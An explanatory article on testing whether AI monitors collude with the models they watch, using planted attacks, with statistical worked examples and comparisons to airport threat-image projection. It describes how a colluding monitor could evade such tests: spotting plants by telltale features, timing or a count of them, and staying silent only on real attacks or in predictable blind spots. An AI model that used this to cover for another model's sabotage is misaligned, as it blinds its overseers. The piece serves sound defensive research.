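# Synthetic honeypots for testing whether AI monitors collude with the models they watch

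## What planted attacks test, and why a monitor might stay silent

AI developers increasingly use one AI model to check the work of another. The policy model does the work, such as writing code, running commands or sending messages. The monitor reads the policy model's actions and reports suspicious ones. A planted attack, also known as a synthetic honeypot, is a harmful-looking action that developers fabricate and show to the monitor as if it were real. They know the monitor should report it, so they can check whether it does. The technique comes from AI control, which is research on getting useful work from models that may be acting against the people who run them.

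*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how AI companies monitor their own internal agents. After the agents act, monitors read the transcripts and flag what looks suspicious, then people examine the flagged activity and decide how to respond. A monitor can also check actions before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to break out of a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. In both cases, people review only what the monitor flags.

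*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) combines several of Anthropic's published figures. The company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those after automated filtering and summarising. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so a person reads about one in every one or two million. This estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, the monitor would still be the only check on nearly every transcript.

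So the choice of monitor matters a good deal. The cautious choice is a trusted model, usually an older or weaker one that developers have good reason to think incapable of plotting against them. But a weak model may not understand what a strong one is doing. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave agents a side task to carry out alongside an ordinary one and had another model review their actions for signs of it. The reviewer's accuracy at detecting the side task depended on the relative strength of the two models.

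Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Organisms of Collusion* that the reason for using a second copy of the policy model as the monitor is that the policy model could outsmart a weaker one. But the copy shares any flaws of the original, so developers who cannot rule out that the policy model would sabotage their work also cannot rule out that the copy would cover up the sabotage. An untrusted monitor is one capable enough that its developers cannot rule out that it would lie to them. It is often a copy of the policy model, but it doesn't have to be.

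When monitoring works, people step in. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run went on for another two and a half hours. If the monitor doesn't flag the behaviour, that review never starts. A week with few flags looks the same whether the policy model behaved well or the monitor deliberately didn't flag its misbehaviour.

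### One planted attack from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether its monitor would notice a backdoor. An engineer takes the transcript of an ordinary job, in which the policy model tidied up the login code of an internal tool, and adds a change nobody asked for, a line that accepts a fixed password. She records the attack and its location in a separate file that the monitor cannot read. Then she puts the transcript into the monitor's queue among several thousand real ones, with the same formatting and similar file paths and time stamps, so that (if she has done it well) only the attack sets it apart.

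The monitor reads the transcript and returns a suspicion score, say from 0 to 10. If the company flags scores of 7 or higher, an 8 counts as a catch and a 3 as a miss. The engineer compares the verdict with her file, records the result, and removes the fabricated transcript so that nobody investigates a backdoor that does not exist.

One such result means very little. After a hundred, she can calculate a miss rate, which is 8 per cent if the monitor reported 92 of them. How the monitor handles the ordinary transcripts in the queue matters too. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted attack, but it would be useless because the few people who read flags couldn't keep up.

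The 8 per cent figure applies to real attacks only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them. GovAI recommends that companies ensure this resemblance, because the estimates are uninformative without it. This is difficult because the attacks that should worry a developer most are the ones nobody has caught yet, so the developer has no examples to copy.

### Four reasons for a miss

Say the score was a 3. The engineer's file shows that the monitor missed the backdoor and leaves open why.

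A monitor that stays silent about a planted attack may well have failed to detect it. Before training any misbehaviour into their models, Rivera and colleagues tested two ordinary open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, as monitors. These untrained models missed 71 to 79 per cent of the items in which an AI recommended a research option that would undermine safety, because the items were difficult and not because the models were colluding. The wording and layout of the question also affected the results. The untrained Llama model missed 49 per cent of the wrong anatomy answers it should have flagged when the prompt format was unfamiliar, but miss rates were 9 per cent or less in formats that both models could handle.

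An automated check can also fail because it never examines the right transcript. In 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Because of the volume and time pressure, it relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. Their search missed a set in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident beyond the three the company had already disclosed.

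A monitor's honest miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to report even when it is trying to catch them. Every monitor has one, as does every human reviewer. Anyone who suspects a monitor of collusion first needs this rate as a baseline for judging its failures to report.

Bias is harder to spot. A biased monitor sees what an action does but judges it too kindly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action as safer when the layout of the conversation presents it as their own earlier output. They think this is unlikely to have the same cause as collusion between scheming models (models that pursue hidden aims of their own), but the consequences are similar, since the monitor is lenient toward its own work. A biased monitor is still trying to catch attacks, so its misses count toward the honest miss rate. A planted attack may not trigger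 this bias, though, because an engineer's fabricated backdoor is not the monitor's own output.

A monitor may also stay silent because it has an incentive to approve actions. Developers might mark it down in training for every false alarm, because false alarms waste scarce reading time, while most missed attacks go unpunished because nobody learns of them. The monitor would then drift towards passing borderline actions, as readily for an unrelated model as for a copy of itself. Or the monitor and the policy model might share a reward for finished tasks, so that the monitor gains whenever the policy model's work goes through. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses the term secret collusion for agents that cooperate behind their overseer's back, and notes that they can do so without being asked.

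A monitor colludes, in the strict sense, when it recognises that it should report an action but approves it or fails to report it, to the benefit of the model it checks or of both. Rivera and colleagues define collusion in nearly the same way, as recognising a misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable. Control researchers worry about the deliberate form. Khullar and colleagues summarise a hypothesis from earlier work that a powerful model might not report an action as malicious when it infers that another copy of itself took the action and that it is not being evaluated. The copies would not need to exchange messages, because each could predict the other's behaviour from its own.

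The boundary between an incentive and deliberate collusion is not sharp. A monitor that recognises bad work but passes it because it is rewarded for doing so already fits the definition of collusion, even if it has no plan. The difference that matters to testers is that a deliberate colluder stays silent on real attacks but speaks up on tests.

### Telling the reasons apart

Rivera and colleagues used sabotage items so hard that a plain count of approvals would have made honest models look like colluders. They therefore counted an approval as collusion only when the monitor's written reasoning identified the sabotage, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether it had. In one transcript, a model they had trained to collude writes that the recommendation is sabotage, then gives the verdict that there is none.

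The evidence will usually be less clear. Under the same criterion, a monitor that recognised the sabotage but left this out of its written reasoning would be mistaken for a weak monitor that had missed it. Looking inside the model may not settle the matter either. The main finding of *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* is that detectors trained on models' internal activations picked up the instruction to collude, not the decision to do so. It is unclear what such a detector could pick up when nobody gave an instruction.

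Another problem with relying on behaviour alone is distinguishing coordination from correlation, which *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes as the fundamental challenge of monitoring AI systems. Two models trained on the same data may fail on the same cases without either taking the other into account. Two copies of a model that overlook the same backdoor leave no record like the meeting minutes that investigators of a human cartel might find, and a shared blind spot is often the likelier explanation.

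A small calculation shows what this does to a test. Write *m* for the honest miss rate and *c* for the share of recognised real attacks on which the monitor colludes. On real attacks its total miss rate is then

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*.

With *m* at 8 per cent and *c* at 50 per cent, the monitor misses 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.54, or 54 per cent of real attacks. If it can tell planted attacks from real ones and colludes only on the real ones, it misses 8 per cent of the plants, as an honest monitor would, and the developers record a miss rate of 8 per cent. If it cannot tell them apart and still colludes half the time, the developers record the true rate of 54 per cent.

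A missed plant is rather weak evidence of deliberate collusion, because the most capable colluder is the one most likely to have recognised the plant and reported it. Inability, bias and a badly designed incentive all explain the miss at least as well. Khullar and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that collusion-like failures may not be decisive evidence of scheming, and that such failures can still occur when intentional scheming has been ruled out. A developer who relies on the monitor has reason to care about both deliberate collusion and unintended failures, because an attack the monitor doesn't report does the same damage in either case.

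### Measuring a monitor and deterring it

Planted attacks can deter collusion as well as measure it. People tend to conflate these two uses, although they have different requirements.

Deterrence works on a monitor that would like to collude but cannot tell which attacks are planted. Every time it stays silent on something that looks like an attack, it takes a gamble. Let *q* be the share of attack-like items that are plants, *G* what the monitor gains by letting a real attack through, and *L* what it loses when its developers catch it being silent on a plant. Silence then pays only if

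(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*.

If real attacks are rare, developers need to plant only a few to make *q* high. Suppose the policy model attempts one attack a month and the developers plant nine. Then *q* is 0.9, and the monitor benefits from staying silent only if letting one real attack succeed is worth more than nine times what it loses from being discovered once.

The argument's weak points are all in its assumptions. Some feature of real attacks may give them away, in which case the monitor's *q* for those attacks is close to 0 instead of 0.9. The loss *L* has to be something the monitor acts to avoid, such as retraining or replacement, and a given model may not act to avoid these. *G* could be enormous if the one attack that gets through disables the monitoring.

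Measurement and deterrence also conflict over what the monitor should know. Measurement works best when the monitor doesn't suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues caution that tests with deliberately seeded flaws plausibly overstate real detection, because human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Deterrence requires the monitor to suspect that any attack, including a real one, might be a test. A monitor that reports everything because any item might be a plant is doing what its developers want, even if its score is little evidence of how it would behave once the planting stopped.

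There is little evidence on whether AI systems respond to this sort of pressure. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a rough trial with agents that make market decisions. Telling the agents that someone would monitor their behaviour, their thoughts or both generally reduced collusion, but only marginally. In one condition, an agent with an implicit prompt to collude did so significantly more after learning that someone would monitor its thoughts, while its written reasoning looked no more collusive than before. The trial does not refute the case for deterrence, because market agents are not monitors and a sentence in a prompt is much weaker than a record of plants that carry consequences. But it is a reason not to take deterrence for granted, and it casts some doubt on scoring methods that rely on a monitor's written reasoning to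 show what it recognised.

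## A worked example: how many planted attacks are enough

Suppose a company lets a policy model write code changes for its internal tools over 50 weeks. An untrusted monitor, which is a copy of the policy model, reviews each change before it goes live. An engineer needs about two hours to fabricate a convincing attack, add it to the review queue and check the verdict. The company can spare 600 hours, enough for 300 planted attacks. Its security team guesses that the policy model will attempt three real attacks during the 50 weeks. The company and its figures are fictional, and the calculations are illustrations rather than published results.

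Three hundred plants are plenty for some purposes and far too few for others.

### If the monitor made no honest mistakes

In the easiest case the monitor recognises every attack and stays silent on a random share *c* of them, planted or real. It reports any one plant with probability 1 − *c*, so it reports all *n* of them with probability

(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

With *c* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, this comes to 0.049, so a monitor that colludes on one attack in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record. If the company had stopped at 100 plants, the chance would have been 37 per cent.

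We can also use the formula backwards, to find the highest collusion share that is still plausible after a perfect record. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *c* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. If none of *n* patients had a complication, and *n* is above 30, they apply the rule to conclude that the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

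To lower the bound from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the company would need 3,000 planted attacks and 6,000 hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ordinary software and calculates that showing a failure probability of at most one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. Its solution is to prove most of the program correct and sample only the rest, but nobody has a comparable proof that a language model will report the attacks it detects.

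One per cent is the highest plausible rate after 300 clean results, not an estimate of the actual rate. Someone who began by thinking every rate equally likely would now expect a rate of about 0.33 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95 per cent bound to be conservative can backfire when the number is used in further calculations, and recommends stating prior beliefs openly. A company that has already seen copies of this model cover for one another should start from a more pessimistic belief than "every rate equally likely".

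The bound also covers only a single attack. If the monitor colludes on 1 per cent of attacks, the chance that at least one of three gets past it is about 3 per cent, but if the policy model can try 100 times, the chance is 63 per cent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap between one attempt and many for tests of dangerous capabilities, in which an agent has to pass a chain of milestones. With four milestones and ten failed test runs at each, the record supports a claim of "at most a 1 per cent chance of success" for up to 169 attempts if every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Developers who block an attack but leave the policy model running with its half-finished work intact are closer to the second case.

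### Honest mistakes hide dishonest ones

Even an honest monitor misses some attacks. Suppose this one would miss 5 per cent when honest, or about 15 of the 300 plants. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of a little under 4, so the company has to decide how many misses should raise an alarm. If it chooses 22, an honest monitor will set off the alarm about one time in twenty.

Collusion raises the total miss rate by the formula given earlier, and this monitor colludes on plants and real attacks alike.

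| Collusion on recognised attacks | Total miss rate | Expected misses in 300 | Chance of 22 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15 | 5% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 18 | 18% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 29 | 94% |

So the company has a more than 90 per cent chance of catching a monitor that colludes on 5 per cent of attacks, but a less than 20 per cent chance of catching one that colludes on 1 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the 1 per cent colluder, it would need roughly 4,900 planted attacks, compared with 230 if the monitor made no honest mistakes. Halving *c* roughly quadruples the number needed, rather than doubling it as it would without honest mistakes, because the extra misses have to stand out from the random variation in the honest ones.

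*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems in general, derives the number of test cases from two error rates that testers fix in advance, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of overlooking a real fault. It also gives a formula for the margin of error, which is about 1.96 × √(miss rate / *n*) at 95 per cent confidence. For this monitor the margin is 2.5 percentage points either way, and narrowing it to one point would take about 1,900 plants. The paper adds that obtaining enough labelled cases is usually very time-consuming. Plants that have to fool a capable model take particularly long to produce.

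More plants don't help if the company has the baseline wrong. Suppose the honest miss rate is 6 per cent, not the assumed 5. An honest monitor then trips the alarm about one time in five, as often as a monitor with a 5 per cent rate that colludes on another 1 per cent. With 4,900 plants and the alarm threshold adjusted to match, the honest monitor would trip it about nine times in ten. The company therefore can't take the baseline from the suspected monitor's own score. A weaker trusted model is a poor substitute because it makes different mistakes, and usually more of them.

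An honest monitor with a 5 per cent miss rate lets at least one of the three real attacks through about 14 per cent of the time. Random collusion on a further 1 per cent of attacks raises this to about 17 per cent. Random collusion that is too rare for 300 planted attacks to detect therefore adds little to the harm from honest mistakes, but collusion that falls mainly on real attacks is far more dangerous.

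### Making collusion a bad bet

In theory, deterrence requires fewer planted attacks than measurement. Under the earlier condition, the monitor benefits from staying silent only when the odds that an attack is real rather than planted exceed *L*/*G*, where *L* is its loss if caught and *G* is its gain if a real attack gets through. With 300 planted attacks and three real ones, the odds are 1 to 100. If the monitor can't tell them apart, it benefits from silence only when *G* is more than 100 times *L*.

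Game theorists have studied bets of this kind since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on treaty inspections. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that a state complies with a treaty if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + *G*/*L*), where *G* is its gain from undetected cheating and *L* is the sanction. A monitor that stays silent escapes detection only if the attack was real, which here has a probability of 1/101. Putting 1/101 into the inequality gives *G* < 100 × *L*, so the two conditions agree.

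However, a monitor may lose little by staying silent. An honest monitor misses about 15 plants, so the company can't replace it for a single miss. Suppose the company replaces it only at 22 misses. If an otherwise honest monitor deliberately stays silent on one plant, its chance of reaching 22 rises by less than three percentage points, because the count will probably end well below or well above 22 either way. *L* is then about 3 per cent of what the monitor would lose by being replaced. A gain of only about three times the loss from replacement would make one silence worthwhile, even with 100 plants for every real attack.

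The company could recover some of the lost deterrence by planting attacks so obvious that a competent monitor almost never misses them by accident, and treating every miss as serious. But a subtle real attack doesn't look like an obvious plant, so the monitor can report the obvious ones and still risk letting the subtle one through.

False alarms weaken deterrence too. A monitor that may be removed for honest mistakes gains less by being honest. When Avenhaus adds false alarms to his model and lets the inspector decide privately whether to check at all, reliable compliance is no longer an equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone). He restores it by having the inspector always check and announce the checking rule in a way the other side believes. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. An AI developer would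 have to tell the monitor that the planted attacks will continue, and the monitor would have to believe it. It might not, because developers have told models many false things in tests.

### What an imperfect plant is worth

Avenhaus uses the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money stops gaining from fare-dodging once the chance of a check multiplied by the fine equals the fare. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough. He reports that Munich's real figures roughly satisfied this rule, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus says one reason was that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

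The same thing happens to the company if its plants look different from real attacks. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a feature in a real attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a plant, measures how serious the problem is. Suppose half of all real attacks use a live password to a production system, but only one plant in 200 does, because engineers are nervous about putting live passwords into fabricated attacks. The ratio is then 0.5/0.005, or 100.

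To find the odds that an attack with a live password is real, the monitor multiplies the original odds of 1 to 100 by this ratio of 100, which gives 1 to 1. Counting gives the same answer, since about 1.5 of the 300 plants contain a live password, and so do about 1.5 of the three real attacks. For attacks with a live password, 100 plants per real attack deter no better than one perfect plant per real attack would.

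| Likelihood ratio | Odds that the attack is real | Silence pays if *G* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 100 × *L* |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | 10 × *L* |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | *L* |
| 1,000 | 10 to 1 | *L*/10 |

The test also becomes less sensitive. A monitor that stays silent only when it sees a live password misses just one or two more plants than an honest one. It reaches the alarm threshold of 22 about 10 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for an honest monitor, yet it lets through every real attack that uses a live password. When the password is absent, the odds that an attack is real fall to 1 in 200, so the monitor has even more reason than before to report it and will do very well on most plants.

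The company can fix this by planting 30,000 attacks instead of 300, or by putting live passwords into half of its plants. The second option takes less work, but a fabricated attack with a working password is a security hazard if anyone loses track of it. In general, halving the likelihood ratio deters as much as doubling the number of plants. A team is usually better off finding out how its existing plants differ from real attacks than fabricating another hundred. But it can't calculate the ratio without knowing what real attacks look like, and it may not have seen any.

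### Spending the budget at once or over 50 weeks

The company could plant all 300 attacks before it relies on the monitor and budget the whole sum for an upfront audit, or it could plant six a week throughout the deployment.

Planting the attacks upfront gives an answer before any real attack takes place. If the monitor colludes at random on 5 per cent of attacks, the company has a 94 per cent chance of finding out in time to choose another monitor. Planting six a week gives the same 94 per cent chance of finding out by the end, but on average the 22nd miss comes in week 38, after about two of the three real attacks.

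The upfront plan assumes that the monitor can't tell the trial period from deployment. If it can't, upfront plants deter as well as later ones, since any attack it sees is still 100 times more likely to be planted than real. But if it can work out the date, for example from time stamps or version numbers, or has learned that companies test before they deploy, it can tell that every attack it sees during deployment is real. The upfront plants then no longer deter it, and they don't measure its later behaviour either, because it can report everything during the trial and behave differently later.

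A simulation by Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, shows how much detection depends on whether a firm knows when it will be checked. A simulated firm reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks four of them. A firm that knows which four reports truthfully in those rounds and overstates by five percentage points in the rest, and the auditor never catches it. When the auditor keeps the same kind of schedule secret, it catches a firm that always overstates, and also one that guesses at the schedule, in all 30 runs. The comparison isolates the effect of secrecy, but the known-schedule result is true by construction, and the simulation has no payoffs, so it doesn't show what a firm would choose to do.

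Knowing how many planted attacks remain can be as useful to a colluder as knowing the date. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who spreads a few inspections over many periods while the other side counts them. If the inspector can commit to a strategy, the other side behaves legally for as long as inspections remain. A monitor that could keep count, for instance through saved notes, would know when the 300th planted attack had passed. The company can avoid this by having no fixed total and deciding at random each day whether to plant anything.

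The upfront plan also works only if the monitor stays the same. Suppose the monitor stops reporting attacks after an update in week 26. A company that planted all its attacks beforehand would have no record of the change. A company that plants six a week would see all six missed, which would happen with an honest monitor less than once in ten million weeks. Gradual drift is harder to see in such small batches. An honest monitor misses at least one of its six plants in about one week in four, and a monitor that also colludes on 5 per cent of attacks misses at least one in a little under half of all weeks.

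Economists who study inspections have reached similar conclusions about timing. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model a regulator that inspects a firm both to learn its quality and to keep it trying. The regulator should inspect at fixed intervals if it mainly wants information, and at random, with the same chance at every moment, if it mainly wants to motivate the firm. When both matter, it should wait a set period after each inspection and then inspect at random. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle find that random inspections are optimal where work mainly prevents breakdowns, which fairly describes a monitor's job.

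The field evidence mostly supports random timing. Inspectors of US nursing homes arrive unannounced but on a fairly regular cycle. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found that the homes slacken after an inspection and increase their effort as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern. They estimated that unpredictable timing would increase effort as much as 12 per cent more inspections would (10 per cent in a later version of the paper), with little loss of information. That gain is real but modest compared with the factors of 100 that a test can lose when its planted attacks are unrealistic.

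More checks can make things worse. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, ran a field experiment with Chile's fisheries service, which bans sales of Pacific hake every September. They varied how often officials visited street markets and how predictable the visits were, then sent mystery shoppers to ask for the fish. Predictable visits did little, because vendors hid the hake or put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the officials' routine faster. Less frequent, unpredictable visits reduced sales considerably. Similarly, if a monitor gets feedback on the planted attacks it misses, each plant gives it another example of what plants look like. The likelihood ratio may then rise with the number of plants and cancel some of the benefit. A monitor that keeps no memory between jobs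 and isn't trained on the results can't learn this way.

It can also help to concentrate the plants in one place. Suppose *G* is 150 times *L*. Spreading the plants evenly, with 100 per real attack, deters nothing. If the company instead puts all 300 into login code, where it expects one of the three attacks, and tells the monitor so, silence there pays only if *G* exceeds 300 × *L*. This deters collusion on one attack instead of none. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, make this argument about police and support it with traffic data from Belgium. In the Barcelona School of Economics' summary, drivers slow down on a road where they know the police have concentrated their resources, but have little reason to if checks are spread thinly across every road. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* similarly finds that when monitoring is inefficient,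 it is better to announce what the test will cover. The drawback is that the monitor also learns which code contains no plants.

For this company, a split looks better than either extreme. With 150 plants upfront and an alarm at 13 misses, it still has a 71 per cent chance of catching, before deployment, a monitor that colludes on 5 per cent of attacks. The other 150, planted at random times, leave 50 plants for every real attack, so a monitor with access to the date needs a *G* of more than 50 × *L*. The company should also hold some of these back for updates. On outside reviews of AI developers, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests regular reviews as a baseline and extra ones after material changes, which would include a new version of the monitor or the policy model.

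### When the monitor doesn't collude at random

The rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the method notes. A monitor that chooses when to collude violates both conditions.

The results of planted attacks may not be independent. Suppose that in any given week there is a 2 per cent chance that something in the monitor's instructions or in the project it is reviewing makes it stay silent on every attack. If the company runs all 300 plants in one week, it has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, because the 300 results amount to a single observation of one week. If it spreads the same 300 plants over 50 weeks, at six a week, it has a 64 per cent chance of testing during at least one bad week.

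Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that a limit on the average success rate of attacks doesn't limit the risk of a whole campaign. In their example, a hidden variable, drawn once per campaign, decides whether all attempts succeed or all fail. Two successes in a row are then as likely as one, even when the average rate is low. The limit therefore has to hold after every possible history of attempts. They call the step from test conditions to deployment the transport assumption, and note that the audit doesn't test it.

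The policy model also chooses where to attack, and engineers may have put their plants elsewhere. Say the monitor stays silent only on changes to one obscure payment library that makes up 1 per cent of the code. If engineers spread the plants evenly over the code, about three land in that library, and the company can't distinguish three misses from bad luck. But the policy model is a copy of the monitor, so it may be able to predict the blind spot and aim all three real attacks there. In that case, the monitor's silence raises its miss rate by about a percentage point on plants and to 100 per cent on real attacks. The library works as a collusion signal with a likelihood ratio of 100, even if every plant perfectly imitates an attack. The company would do better to put its plants where an attacker would want to strike.

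Suppose the company starts by giving a 10 per cent chance that its monitor colludes at random on 1 per cent of attacks, and otherwise thinks it honest. Assume also that the monitor never misses an attack by mistake. If the monitor reports all of the first 300 planted attacks, the company should lower its estimate from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if the company is worried about a monitor that colludes only on real attacks and can always recognise them, neither 300 nor 300,000 clean results should change the 10 per cent estimate, because such a monitor would report every planted attack.

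## Human inspectors tested with planted cases: airport screeners and crime laboratories

Airports and a few crime laboratories have hidden planted cases among real ones for years. Their records provide two numbers that were made up for the worked example: how often inspectors recognise a planted case as a test, and how far a good score on planted cases carries over to more realistic ones.

### Weapons that exist only on the screen

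Airport screeners, who check X-rays of passengers' bags, almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that inserts a recorded X-ray of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The system typically projects an item into between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had projected an item. If it had, the screener examines the bag's X-ray again without the projection; if not, staff search the bag. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate, the share of projected items they catch, falls below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their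 hit rates.

The second look at the bag has an easily forgotten counterpart in AI monitoring, which is checking the rest of a flagged transcript. The engineer in the earlier example added a fabricated backdoor to the transcript of a real job, which could also contain a real attack. If the monitor flags the transcript and she just removes it from the queue, nobody has checked the real part.

Projection also changes the performance it measures. People overlook rare targets more often than common ones, and airports project fake threats partly to make threats less rare. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the system projected an item into 2.9 per cent of bags, or about one in 35, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them. Their hit rates would probably be lower without the projections.

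### How many projected threats make a dependable score

The airport's data cover 1,199,838 projected threats and 728 screeners from July 2015 to June 2019. Buser and colleagues first asked how many projections it takes to rank screeners consistently. Some fake weapons are much harder to see than others, so a screener may score poorly just because they were shown more of the difficult ones.

Psychologists call the consistency of a score its reliability. Write *T* for the variance in screeners' true hit rates, meaning how much they really differ in skill, and *E* for the variance that luck adds to a score. Reliability is the share of the total that comes from skill:

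*r* = *T* / (*T* + *E*).

At a reliability of 0.7, 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and 30 per cent is noise. A test *k* times as long leaves *T* unchanged and divides *E* by *k*. Substituting *E*/*k* for *E* and rearranging gives the reliability of the longer test:

*r*ₖ = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910. If 100 projections give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 1.4/1.7, or 0.82, and it takes about 386 to reach 0.9. Each further increase in reliability of the same size requires adding more projections than the one before.

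The formula assumes that the luck in one event is independent of the luck in the next. This assumption might easily fail at an airport, where no two images are alike and screeners' skill can change over six months, so Buser and colleagues checked it. They randomly split each screener's events into two equal groups, calculated a hit rate for each group, and measured how closely the two rates agreed across all screeners. They repeated the split 10,000 times for each test length, and the agreement grew with length almost exactly as the formula predicts.

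| Reliability wanted | Projections needed, first half-year | Projections needed, last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the mean hit rate stayed below 90 per cent. That is good enough for sorting people into groups, but for decisions about one person, such as sending someone back for training, the usual advice is at least 0.8. A reliability of 0.9 required 728 projections, and no screener saw that many in the last half-year.

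The requirement doubled because the screeners' scores rose. Once the average passed 90 per cent, most screeners scored near the top, and *T* shrank faster than *E*. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had only learned to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images a year, so many fakes could stay in use for years, and the system gave feedback every time one appeared. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images as the average approaches 90 per cent.

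The figure of 100 does not apply to an AI monitor. Reliability measures how well a test separates the members of a group, and a company with one monitor has no group to compare. The company needs to know the miss rate itself, which takes far more plants, as the worked example showed. The formula is more useful to a company choosing among several monitors, but the ceiling applies there too, because plants that every monitor catches do not help tell them apart.

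### From projected weapons to real ones

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people it had recruited tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results with each screener's hit rate on projections in the half-year before and after the test. They report 1,184 covert tests in the analysis and 1,194 in the description of the sample, a difference too small to matter. Screeners averaged 1,072 projections but only two or three covert tests each.

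Screeners caught 79 per cent of the real items, and those with higher projection hit rates caught more. A rise of one standard deviation in the projection hit rate multiplied the odds of catching a real item by 1.48 according to the paper's text, or 1.46 according to its results table. At that rate, a screener one standard deviation above the average would catch about 85 per cent of real items, and a screener one standard deviation below would catch about 72 per cent. The effect is moderate, and earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff and colleagues (2017), whom Buser and colleagues cite, had found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

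The difficulty of the test mattered much more than the screener's projection score. The airport's quality team rated each covert test for complexity, and the odds of detection were about one-eighth as high for the most complex tests as for the simplest. By my reading of the same model, a screener would need a projection score more than five standard deviations higher to offset that difference.

Averages over planted cases therefore depend heavily on how many hard ones the tester includes.

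Screeners also caught a larger share of projected weapons than of real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90 per cent of projections should not be expected to catch 90 per cent of actual threats. Projection scores can be used to compare screeners and track a team's improvement, but they overstate how well screeners detect real threats. An AI developer mostly needs to know a monitor's actual detection rate, because the developer has to decide how many missed attacks it can tolerate.

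For the same reason, the researchers do not want airports to drop covert tests. Screeners who see threats only as projections may come to assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it projected nothing. Covert tests also cover bag searches and pat-downs, which projection leaves out. But a covert test is still a planted case, though a more realistic one, and the researchers did not compare projection scores with the detection of real smugglers.

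### What gives a fake away

One likely reason for the gap is that many projections look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, began by interviewing nine screeners about the flaws they noticed at work. Five described items in impossible positions, such as a weapon seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe or floating at an angle among neatly packed belongings. Four mentioned images that had no technical flaw but made no sense as a crime, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. All nine said that nothing outside the image, such as a noise or a short delay, revealed the projections.

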